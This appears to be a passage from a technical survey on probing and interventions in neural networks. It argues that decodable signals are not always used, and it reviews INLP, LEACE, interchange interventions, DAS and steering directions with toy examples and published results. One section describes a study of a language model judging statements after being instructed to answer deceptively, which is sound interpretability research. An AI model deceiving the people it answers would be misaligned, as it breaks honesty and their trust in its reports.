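After an edit to one layer's activations, a retrained probe can adjust to the change, but the network's later layers keep their old weights. The probe may therefore recover a class that those layers can no longer detect. A frozen probe also keeps its old weights, but it may not use the same directions as the later layers. Setting u to 0 reduces the network to chance, while both probes still score 100%.

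Belrose and colleagues made a similar comparison with the tuned lens, before and after further training. They fitted one lens to LLaMA 13B and another to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They then used LLaMA's affine maps, unchanged, with Vicuna's output matrix. On chat conversations, LLaMA's maps matched Vicuna's output about as well as Vicuna's own maps did, and on general text they were only slightly worse. The extra training had evidently left the format of the middle layers largely intact, as far as the lens could detect.

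## From decodable to used: the argument and the interventions that test it

None of the readouts described so far can settle whether a network uses a class signal. Getting from "decodable" to "used" takes an argument with four premises:

1. A readout predicts the class from the layer's activations on held-out data.
2. Neither the probe's own capacity nor a confound in the data explains its success.
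3. Later layers read the same signal that the readout reads.
4. The network's output depends on what those layers read.

A probe's accuracy can establish that the class is decodable. Measuring accuracy on untrained networks, random labels or data that separate the class from its correlates can rule out the other explanations. But no accuracy score is evidence for or against the last two premises, because a probe's score depends only on the activations and the labels. Replacing every weight after the probed layer with a random number would make the network output nonsense, but the probe would classify every example as before.

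In the network with the disconnected unit, no later layer takes input from the unit that the probe relies on. A signal can also feed into a later layer without affecting the output. Suppose a signal s is always 0 or 1, and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, s − 5). The unit has a nonzero weight on s but outputs 0 for every input, so a connection in the weights, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the network uses the signal.

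Kriegeskorte and Douglas include the missing premises in their definition of "represent". For them, a pattern of neural activity represents something only if it serves to convey information about it to later regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. By that definition, a probe alone cannot show that a layer represents a class.

Testing the last two premises requires an intervention. Researchers edit the activation, run the rest of the network on the edited version, and see whether the output changes. They can remove the signal, swap it between two inputs, or add to it.

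### Removing the signal

The simplest removal subtracts an activation's component along one direction. If w is a vector of length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Now w·h′ = w·h − w·h = 0, so a probe with weights w gives every input the same score. A new probe may still find the class along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, removes its directions from every activation, and repeats this on what is left until no probe clearly beats the majority-class baseline. If W is the probe's weight matrix and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, each round computes h′ = (I − W⁺W)h. Since WW⁺W = W, that probe's scores Wh′ are all zero.

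In the disconnected-unit network, INLP needs two rounds. The first removes the idle unit v, and the network's predictions stay the same. The second removes u, which determines the output, and accuracy falls to chance. The final result alone would suggest that the network uses the class signal, but the network uses only the signal in u, and the original probe read v. The result shows only the combined effect of everything INLP removed. It also needs a control, since removing any two independent directions from a two-unit layer would also reduce accuracy to chance.

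A later method, *LEACE* (2023), removes the signal in one step by making the class averages equal. Consider a probe with all its weights at zero and its constants set to the best constant guess. If every class has the same average activation, no small change in the weights lowers the loss. The loss is convex, so no large change lowers it either, just as with XOR. For two classes, let δ be the difference between the centroids, μ the average activation and Σ the covariance of the activations. The edit is

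h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

On average, the number in brackets differs by exactly 1 between the classes, so subtracting δ times that number makes the class centroids equal.

In the disconnected-unit network, the bracketed term is v − 0.5 and δ is (0.6, 1). The edit sets v to 0.5 everywhere, raises u by 0.3 for class A and lowers it by 0.3 for class B. As a result, u becomes 0.3 or 1.3 for A and 0.7 or −0.3 for B, averaging 0.5 in both classes. A linear probe fitted by cross-entropy now does no better than a constant guess. But the network predicts B whenever u exceeds 0.5, and every input stays on the same side of that threshold, so all 100 predictions, including the 80 correct ones, are unchanged even though the output depends entirely on u.

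An unchanged output after erasure does not prove that the network ignored the signal. The edit stops newly fitted linear probes from recovering the class, but the network keeps its existing weights and thresholds. A nonlinear readout could still recover the class perfectly here, because the four values of u remain distinct.

### Swapping the signal and adding to it

An interchange intervention takes the signal from another input. To give input 1 the signal of input 2 along the direction w, set

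h′ = h₁ + (w·h₂ − w·h₁)w

Everything perpendicular to w stays as it was. If the network uses the signal along w to tell classes apart, it should now assign input 1 to input 2's class. This prediction is more specific than the one we can make for removal, which is only that something will get worse. The earlier edit to the digit-adding network, which overwrote one unit with its value from another input, was an interchange. In the disconnected-unit network, swapping v between an A input and a B input changes nothing, while swapping u between a correctly classified A input and a correctly classified B input reverses both answers. Swapping between two inputs of the same class is a useful control, because it should not change the predicted class.

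Addition moves every activation by the same amount:

h′ = h + βw

If the next step is a linear output layer in which B's score exceeds A's by a·h plus a constant, adding βw to h changes that difference by β(a·w). Unless w is perpendicular to a, the edit will flip every decision if β is large enough and has the right sign. A successful addition shows that a researcher can steer the output along w. To show that the network's ordinary variation along w matters, the researcher should keep β close to the normal gap between the classes.

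Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. They describe theoretical work that connects the two claims, but note that its proofs apply only to a model's last layer.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove six properties of words, such as part of speech, one at a time from BERT's final 768-dimensional activations. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's own word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. The words were not masked in this experiment, so BERT predicted 94% of them correctly before any edit.

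| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
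| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for removing random directions. This is good evidence that the word-prediction layer uses something close to part of speech.

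Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important to the model's predictions. The evidence for this is weak, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the 738 that encode those relations. Either removal leaves only 30 of 768 directions, which would erase almost any signal.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, since even a correlation of 0.8 would have missed the usual 5% significance threshold. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use a property that can be decoded from it, because one clear counterexample is enough to show this.

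The kinds of errors a model makes after an edit are also evidence about what information it uses. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word, so that BERT had to predict it from context. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 cases before the edit and 3,982 after it. A model that no longer has part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake.

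They also removed properties from earlier layers and then ran the rest of BERT. When words were visible, probes identified the 12 tags with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11, where BERT's accuracy fell by 41 points. When words were hidden, probes identified the tags accurately only towards the last layers, while removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. In both cases, probe accuracy would not have identified the layers where removal mattered most.

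### Where decoding and intervention disagree

A starker mismatch comes from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether models trained on both images and text use that visual training when they solve spatial problems stated only in words. One of the models, the 32-layer Chameleon-7B, answered navigation problems (does a list of steps and turns lead back to the start?) and logic problems (is an expression built from "True", "False", "and" and "or" true?).

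A linear probe that distinguished navigation problems from logic problems scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since only navigation problems contain words like "left" and "forward". They then removed a single direction, the difference between the average text-token vector and the average image-token vector. At layer 5, this lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points, from 42.0% to 14.4%, and raised logic accuracy by 5.6 points. The drop in navigation accuracy was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4, and zero at layer 20.

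The perfect probe curve did not distinguish layer 5 from the other layers. But the probe read the type of problem, whereas the edit removed a contrast between text and images, so the two concerned different signals. A navigation problem has two possible answers, so a model that had only lost its spatial information should score near 50%. The drop to 14% suggests that many answers were no longer valid. The intact logic scores rule out a general breakdown, but not one limited to navigation answers.

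Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse mismatch, in which a direction strongly affects the output but is poor for decoding a given label. Removing the corresponding direction at layer 8 lowered the score on problems about coloured objects by 75.7 points and left a logic task almost unchanged. A probe given only the activation's position along that direction distinguished navigation from logic problems with 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

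#### Images that go unused

Vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model that answers questions about the image. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of a simple readout from the encoder with that of the whole model. In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and the model must find the same point among four candidates in a second photograph with different lighting or viewpoint. Choosing the candidate whose DINOv2 encoder features had the highest cosine similarity to those of the marked point was right 81.9% of the time. The full model built on the same frozen encoder was right 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. When Fu and colleagues replaced the photographs with a blank image, the full model scored 25.1%.

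On four tasks, the same kind of readout generally still worked on the language model's layers, so the information was still present there. Using a blank image is also an intervention, on the input instead of an activation. Its small effect is stronger evidence that the model does not use the information than the gap between readout and answer.

It is less clear what the model fails to use. The readout compares the marked point with each candidate and picks the best match. The activations supply the information needed for that comparison, but not necessarily its result. A language model that never learned to make the comparison would fail even if it used those activations well for other purposes. Fu and colleagues found that, on most tasks, training the language model further helped more than training the encoder or the layer connecting them further, which fits this explanation.

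*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that linear probes on the encoders of two small models reached at least 99.47% accuracy on a question about two circles and on counting the intersections in a line chart, although vision-language models do poorly on such tasks. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the gap between what can be decoded and what a model answers is much larger for shapes and faces that have no name. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used a model's own attention to guide a masking step that highlights the relevant regions of the image. This improved accuracy in several families of models without retraining, so the models had evidently been able to use that evidence but had not given it enough weight.

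#### Signals that training leaves behind

One reason for such gaps is that training only partly removes information the task doesn't need. In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on synthetic data in which they controlled which features mattered. Over training, task-relevant features became easier to decode, while irrelevant ones were only partly suppressed. In one experiment, reported in the supplement, they trained copies of ResNet-50 to recognise either the shape or the texture in an image. The feature a copy was trained to recognise became more decodable than it was in an untrained network, and the other feature became less decodable.

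This makes the untrained network a useful reference point. If a feature is still decodable after training but less so than before, the network probably doesn't use it. The comparison is indirect, however. Hermann and Lampinen also found that an easy feature that weakly predicts the label can suppress a harder one that predicts it better, so a feature's usefulness for the task doesn't guarantee that it survives training.

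Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured something between decoding and intervention. They took the directions a probe reads and calculated how strongly the language model's loss would respond to small movements of the activation along them. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's directions and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, the share of sensitivity in those directions is

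Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

with both sums taken over many tokens. They compare this share with that of a random subspace of equal size, and subtract the result for a probe trained on random word labels. In two Pythia models, probe scores for most properties rose during training and stayed high. Sensitivity along the part-of-speech directions peaked early and then declined. For the disconnected unit, the sensitivity would be exactly zero. A high value, though, shows only that the loss would change if the activation moved in that direction, and the class may not move it that way.

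If a probe fails to predict a model's errors, the model may still be using the signal the probe detects. Goel and colleagues found that probes that spotted corrupted arithmetic almost perfectly were near chance at predicting which corrupted problems a model would get wrong. This would happen if the model ignored the signal. As they acknowledge, it would also happen if the signal were equally strong in every corrupted problem, because a signal that doesn't vary can't distinguish the problems the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

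### How an intervention can mislead

#### Damage to other signals

An edit can lower accuracy by destroying something other than its target. Elazar and colleagues partly controlled for this by removing the same number of random directions. But removing a direction along which activations are large changes them more than removing a typical random direction, so Zhang and colleagues also scaled their random edits to remove the same amount from each activation. In layers 0 to 7 of Chameleon-7B, removing the text–image direction reduced performance on navigation by 15.2 points more than on logic. The scaled random edits reduced performance on logic slightly more than on navigation, by 1.9 points on average.

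As another check, Elazar and colleagues retrained BERT's output layer with the true label of the removed property as an extra input. If the edit destroyed only that property, accuracy should return to its original level. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, it rose to 97%, slightly above the original because the retraining itself added 3 to 4 points. For grammatical relations, it reached only 74%, which confirms that the edit had destroyed much more than that property.

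#### Backup copies

Suppose two units each hold 1 for class B and 0 for class A, and the network predicts B when their sum exceeds 0.5. Setting either unit to 0 changes no prediction, but setting both to 0 makes the network predict A for every input. A researcher who edited one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

Later layers can also rebuild a signal removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes retrained on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. INLP removes only what linear probes can find, and they left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, so the later layers still had information from which to rebuild the tags. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model Emu3 held two copies of a spatial signal, one in the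 early layers and one in the late layers, because removing either harmed the same tasks. The effect in the late layers vanished when they recalculated the direction from real images instead of random image tokens, so the late copy may not exist.

#### Activations the network never produces

Editing an activation may change the output simply because the edited activation is unlike any the later layers received in training. Projection is prone to this because it sets the component along w to zero, which may be far from its usual value. If a coordinate averages 180, as one does in XLNet's final layer, projecting it out shifts every activation by about 180. *LEACE* avoids this shift by removing only deviations from the average.

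Adding a direction carries the same risk. After removing the text–image direction at layer 5, Zhang and colleagues added some of it back at layer 6. In this run, the removal had lowered navigation accuracy from 47.2% to 34.0%. Adding back half a standard deviation raised it to 42.0%, but adding a full standard deviation lowered it to 0%. The improvement at half a standard deviation is weak evidence about that particular direction, because random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 points on average, compared with 8.0 for the text–image direction.

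#### The wrong direction

An edit can fail even when the model uses the signal, because the researcher estimated the signal's direction poorly. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues tried 19 combinations of layers and edit strengths and found no effect. They had calculated the text–image direction from the model's token vectors or from artificial token sequences. When they recalculated it from real photographs passed through the model normally, removing it from layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and left logic accuracy almost unchanged.

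#### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that an edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has two units, p and q, and the network classifies inputs through connections that bypass both. Unit p is 0 for class A and 1 for class B but has no outgoing connections. Unit q is 0 for every input but has a weight of 10 on the score for B.

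Suppose we swap the signal along w = (1, 1)/√2 from a B input, where the units hold (1, 0), into an A input, where they hold (0, 0). The difference along w is 1/√2, so the edited activation is (0.5, 0.5). Unit q is now 0.5, a value it never takes on real inputs, and the score for B rises by 5. If A was ahead by less than 5, the network switches to B, as we would expect if it used w. But p has no effect on anything, and q normally carries no information. The edit uses the unused signal in p to activate a dormant route through q.

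Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet this definition of an illusion. They argued that the cases Makelov, Lange and Nanda had found in real models came from the way they trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic in the example holds either way, so the illusion is still worth checking for. A researcher can split w into the part that later weights ignore and the rest, then swap each part separately. In the example, swapping p alone or q alone does nothing. If Wu and colleagues are right, a result like this is a reason to look further, not proof of an illusion.

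#### Completeness and selectivity

Elazar and colleagues had already named two goals for an edit, removing all of the target property and leaving everything else intact. Canby and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured these goals as completeness and selectivity. They use separately trained probes to check how thoroughly an edit changed the target property and how little it changed other properties. They then take the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low unless both are high. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

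Every method they tested gave up some of one to gain the other, and nonlinear edits almost always had the better combined score. More complete and reliable edits changed the models' behaviour more. So when a linear edit has a small effect, the edit may be incomplete, or the model may hardly use the signal.

The choice of probe also affects how complete an edit appears. After the *LEACE* edit to the disconnected-unit network, a fitted linear probe detected no remaining class information, but a nonlinear probe could still recover every label.

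## Which direction does the network read? Probe weights, centroid differences and regularisation

Many interventions edit an activation along a single direction, which researchers often take from a linear probe. The probe scores an activation by its dot product with a weight vector. Even when the probe is accurate, this vector can lie almost at right angles to every direction that matters to the network's output, although it may seem to be the direction in which the layer stores the class.

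### Weights that cancel interference

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels, one that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and one that picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best decoder gives the two channels weights of equal size and opposite sign, even though the second contains none of the signal. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place.

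A network layer can have the same structure. Suppose that a layer has two units:

- h₁ = s + d
- h₂ = d/10

The signal s is −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The interference d is independent of the class, with mean zero and standard deviation 3. Since h₁ − 10h₂ = s, a probe with weights (1, −10) classifies every example correctly. It gives the second unit ten times as much weight as the first, although the second unit carries no information about the class on its own. The centroids are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the centroid difference points along the first unit alone. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) analyses the general form of this example, in which the second unit is a "suppressor variable".

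Haufe and colleagues distinguish a decoder's weights, which they call a filter, from a pattern, which describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. For a single signal, multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the measurements gives the direction of the pattern. With equally common classes, the two units have variances of 10 and 0.09 and a covariance of 0.9, so

Σw = (10 × 1 − 0.9 × 10, 0.9 × 1 − 0.09 × 10) = (1, 0)

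which is the direction of the centroid difference.

They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each. The weights of an unpenalised logistic classifier had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and a penalty on squared weights raised it to 0.76. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix brought the correlation to at least 0.96 with or without the penalty.

### One probe, two networks

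The pattern describes how activations vary with the class, but it doesn't determine which direction the later layers read. Suppose two networks share the two-unit layer above, so their activations, probe and centroids are identical. The first network predicts B when h₁ is positive, and the second predicts B when h₁ − 10h₂ is positive.

An A input with d = −1 has activation (−2, −0.1), and a B input with d = 2 has activation (3, 0.2). If a network reads the class along some direction, an interchange along that direction should give the A input the B input's score.

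| Score the network computes | A input | B input | A input after a swap along the probe's weights | A input after a swap along the centroid difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −2 | 3 | −1.98 | 3 |
| h₁ − 10h₂ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The swap along the probe's weights changes the activation by only (0.02, −0.20). This barely affects the first network's score but changes the second's exactly as it should. The swap along the centroid difference works exactly in the first network. In the second, it brings in the B input's interference through h₁ without the matching value of h₂ that would cancel it. If that interference had been −4, the edited score would have been −2, and the second network would still have output A.

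Adding a fixed vector gives a different result. If a later score is a·h plus a constant, adding the centroid difference δ to h raises the score by a·δ, which is the gap between the two classes' average scores for any a. Here both networks' scores rise by 2. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe's weights need not change the score by that gap, and here it would raise the first network's score by 0.2 and the second's by 20.

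This is a reason to steer with centroid differences, but later layers are rarely linear, and δ also contains the average difference in anything that correlates with the class, such as text length.

### Why an unregularised probe favours quiet directions

A probe can go wrong even when there is no interference to cancel. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied regression probes, which are trained to predict a number, such as a birth year, by minimising squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights.

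Their derivation uses the principal directions of the activations, a set of perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. Because of this, the squared error has no cross terms, and each direction's weight can be found separately. Let z_j be example j's coordinate along one such direction and f_j its target, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w minimises

Σ(wz_j − f_j)² + λw²

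Setting the derivative to zero gives Σz_j(wz_j − f_j) + λw = 0. Solving for w and dividing through by the number of examples n gives

w = Σz_j f_j / (Σz_j² + λ) = covariance(z, f) / (variance(z) + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the probe divides each direction's covariance with the target by the variance along that direction, so a small covariance can produce a large weight when the variance is low. In a finite sample of size n, even a direction unrelated to the target has a chance covariance with it of about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z is the standard deviation along the direction and σ_f is that of the target. The direction's weight is then about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

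Suppose we fit a probe to 8,000 examples whose target has a standard deviation of 1. A loud direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target gets a weight of 1/4 = 0.25. A quiet, unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets a typical weight of about 11, 45 times larger, so the probe points within 1.3° of the quiet direction. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because the quiet direction adds only about 0.01 to a typical prediction. But an interchange along the probe's weights moves one input only about 0.05% of the way to another along the loud direction. Setting λ to 8 leaves the loud weight at 0.25 and cuts the quiet one to about 0.01.

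The probe in this example is 89° from the loud direction, but its predictions have a correlation above 0.999 with the activations' coordinate along that direction. The ordinary angle between two probes is therefore a poor guide to whether they make the same predictions, which is why Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations. The ordinary angle does matter when editing activations, because it determines how far a step along one direction moves the activation along the other.

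### A toy transformer and a language model

Emneby and colleagues compared their probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses a direction by its causal effect on the network's output. DAS starts from a random direction and performs interchanges along it between many pairs of inputs. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to move the output towards the one that the source input's value implies. For a task with classes, this means maximising the probability of the counterfactual label, as *CausalGym* (2024) describes. The objective does not include decoding error. DAS can also fit several directions at once.

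The first test used a four-layer transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities can be calculated exactly, and so can the right prediction for any set of them. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the three probabilities, used the probes to edit the activation towards chosen values, and compared the output with the right prediction for those values.

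One experiment probed layer 8 of Llama-2-7B for a person's birth year, using 8,000 prompts that ended "was born in 19". It then swapped the component along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade, from 0 to 9, changed to that of the person the component came from. Both errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Network | Direction | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
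|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge probe, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe with the lowest decoding error had the highest intervention loss. In Llama, its loss was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halved that loss, so even the best single direction gave only partial control over the predicted decade.

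Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes in the table on the same data. In a separate check with a fifth of the data held out, the unregularised Llama probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Held-out error would therefore have shown that the unregularised Llama probe was bad, but it would not have revealed the same problem in the toy transformer. There, the unregularised probe had a lower held-out error than the ridge probe (0.00043 against 0.0049), yet editing along its direction had almost no effect.

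They also chose λ by intervention loss, which favours the ridge probe in that column of the table. This can't explain the whole result, because the chosen probes came within 30° of directions that DAS had fitted on interventions alone, even though they tried only about a dozen values of λ and fitted every candidate on decoding alone. But it does make the result less useful in practice, since a researcher who picks λ by decoding error on the fitting data will always choose no penalty, and one who can measure intervention loss could run DAS instead.

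The toy result may be extreme because 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight lay on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues took the activations at the final LayerNorm. If they took its output, one direction has no variance beyond rounding error, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, which forces them to satisfy a linear equation. Even a tiny penalty would remove the weight on such a direction, so the toy result is weak evidence about probes with an ordinary mild penalty.

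In Llama, the unregularised weight was spread over many quiet directions. About 97% of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Directions that have no effect individually might still have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 most heavily weighted ones. They found none that changed the output. Those 100 held only 35% of the squared weight, so the check was not exhaustive.

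### The centroid difference as a limit

As λ grows, λ/n swamps every variance in the ridge formula, and each weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target. With two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1 and an overall average μ, the covariance between activation and label is

½(c₊ − μ) − ½(c₋ − μ) = ½(c₊ − c₋)

Under a very strong penalty, the probe therefore points along the centroid difference. Unequal class sizes change only the length of this vector. With no penalty, the least-squares probe points along Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹δ, so increasing λ turns the probe from discriminant analysis towards the centroid difference. In the two-unit example, the weights are proportional to

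(0.09 + λ/n, −0.9)

As λ/n increases, the probe's weights move from (1, −10) towards (1, 0). They are roughly equal and opposite when λ/n is 0.9, and close to (10, −1) when it is 9.

A logistic probe has the same limit. A strong enough penalty pushes its weights towards zero, so it gives every example nearly the same probability. The gradient of the classification loss is then, up to sign, approximately the sum of the activations, each weighted by its label minus the average label. This sum is again proportional to the centroid difference.

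The large-λ limit is not necessarily the best direction to edit. In both of Emneby and colleagues' networks, intervention loss fell as λ increased and then rose again. In Llama, the ridge probe also turned away from the DAS direction once λ passed its best value. This suggests that a centroid difference would often steer better than an unpenalised probe but worse than a moderately penalised one. This is an inference, because Emneby and colleagues used continuous targets and left logistic probes to future work. For interchanges in the second two-unit network, a centroid difference cannot do better than the unpenalised probe, because a swap along the unpenalised weights is already exact.

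Even with a strong penalty, a probe gives no weight to a direction that has no covariance with the target, however large that direction's variance. In Llama, the top principal direction had a variance of 25,570, but the best ridge probe, whose own direction had a variance of 3.8, gave it little weight.

These results only partly conflict with Haufe and colleagues, who write that regularisation does not make a decoder's weights easier to interpret. In their simulations, the squared penalty did bring the weights closer to the true pattern, but they chose its strength by cross-validation, which selects for good prediction. Their covariance step computes the pattern directly. For a two-class least-squares probe, it gives the direction of the centroid difference, which the ridge probe approaches only as λ goes to infinity.

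### Steering with class averages

Before Emneby and colleagues, several groups had found that the difference between class averages makes a good steering direction. Marks and Tegmark reported that edits along the difference between the averages of true and false statements changed a model's true-or-false judgements more than edits along a logistic probe's weights did. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues found that shifting activations along such a difference made a model's answers more truthful than shifting them along a probe's weights did. *CausalGym* calls the method "surprisingly effective". One explanation, from the ridge derivation, is that a logistic probe with little or no penalty can put large weights on quiet directions.

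The two directions are sometimes nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them across the layers of two language models. For compassion, the average cosine between the logistic direction and the centroid difference was 0.98 or 0.99, so choosing between them hardly matters. For honesty, it was 0.94 in one model and 0.80 (an angle of 37°) in the other, where the classes overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such hard cases because it separates the classes better. That is a reason to use it for detection, but the two-unit networks show that better separation does not necessarily produce a better edit.

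A fair comparison also has to match how much the edits disturb the model, because a step of the same length can disturb it much more along one direction than along another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures how much each edit changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences, and compares directions when that change is equal. The paper notes that edits matched this way may still disturb the model by different amounts on the task.

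*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compared a class-mean direction with a chance baseline, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, by steering models that were judging whether an answer was correct. Moving the activation by one standard deviation along the class-mean direction raised the score for "correct" over "incorrect" by 2.4 logits, compared with 0.002 for the baseline. But going from one standard deviation below to one above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points.

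*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered along the weights of a logistic probe that detected when a model carried an error through its written reasoning. This steering had no more effect than random edits. However, the error rate for the main group of examples was 0.0% at every layer and steering strength, so the test could not have revealed a direction that reduces errors.

#### Known concepts in image classifiers

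Researchers can insert a concept into an image and see which way a network's activation moves. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, did this with timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and the body parts of synthetic birds. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the centroid difference was closer to the true change in activation than the weights of a support vector machine. The weights separated images with the concept from those without it more accurately.

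That comparison shows how the concept changes the activation, not whether the network responds to it. To measure the response, Pahde and colleagues take the dot product of the concept's direction with the gradient of the network's output. An error in the direction can therefore make the network appear to respond to the concept when it doesn't. In a two-dimensional example, they built a classifier whose output did not depend on the concept. The measured response was correctly zero when they used the centroid difference as the direction, but with the probe weights it ranged from positive to negative depending on the angle of the unrelated noise.

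They also retrained networks to stop responding to a direction, with mixed results. An 18-layer ResNet had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma, and its accuracy was 54% when every test image carried a timestamp. Retraining raised this to 60% with the logistic weights and to 73% with the centroid difference. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the centroid difference, and only to 83% with the logistic weights. On the X-rays, accuracy on brightened images was 74% with the logistic weights and 67% with the centroid difference.

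### Features that align with a probe

Some researchers try to find out what a probe relies on by splitting its direction into parts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The paper studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements after being told to answer deceptively.

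They ranked 16,384 features by the dot product between each feature's direction and a truth probe's direction. They also ranked them by how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" responded to small changes in each feature. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the activation and counted how many answers flipped between "True" and "False". Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing features high in both rankings then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for those high only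 in the probe's ranking.

Projecting out the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction did affect the model. Tiwari and colleagues had found it by predicting activations from labels, as a pattern does, so it is closer in kind to a centroid difference than to logistic weights. Ranking features by dot product, which ignores how active each feature is, was a poor guide. Choosing 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which includes their activity, flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the top 16 by dot product. This correction resembles Haufe and colleagues' covariance step, which also accounts for how much each part of the activation varies.

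Almost all the answers that changed went from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one test). Removing a feature takes away its average contribution as well as its variation, so part of the effect could be a constant shift towards "False". Replacing each feature with its average would separate that shift from the effect of losing the variation.

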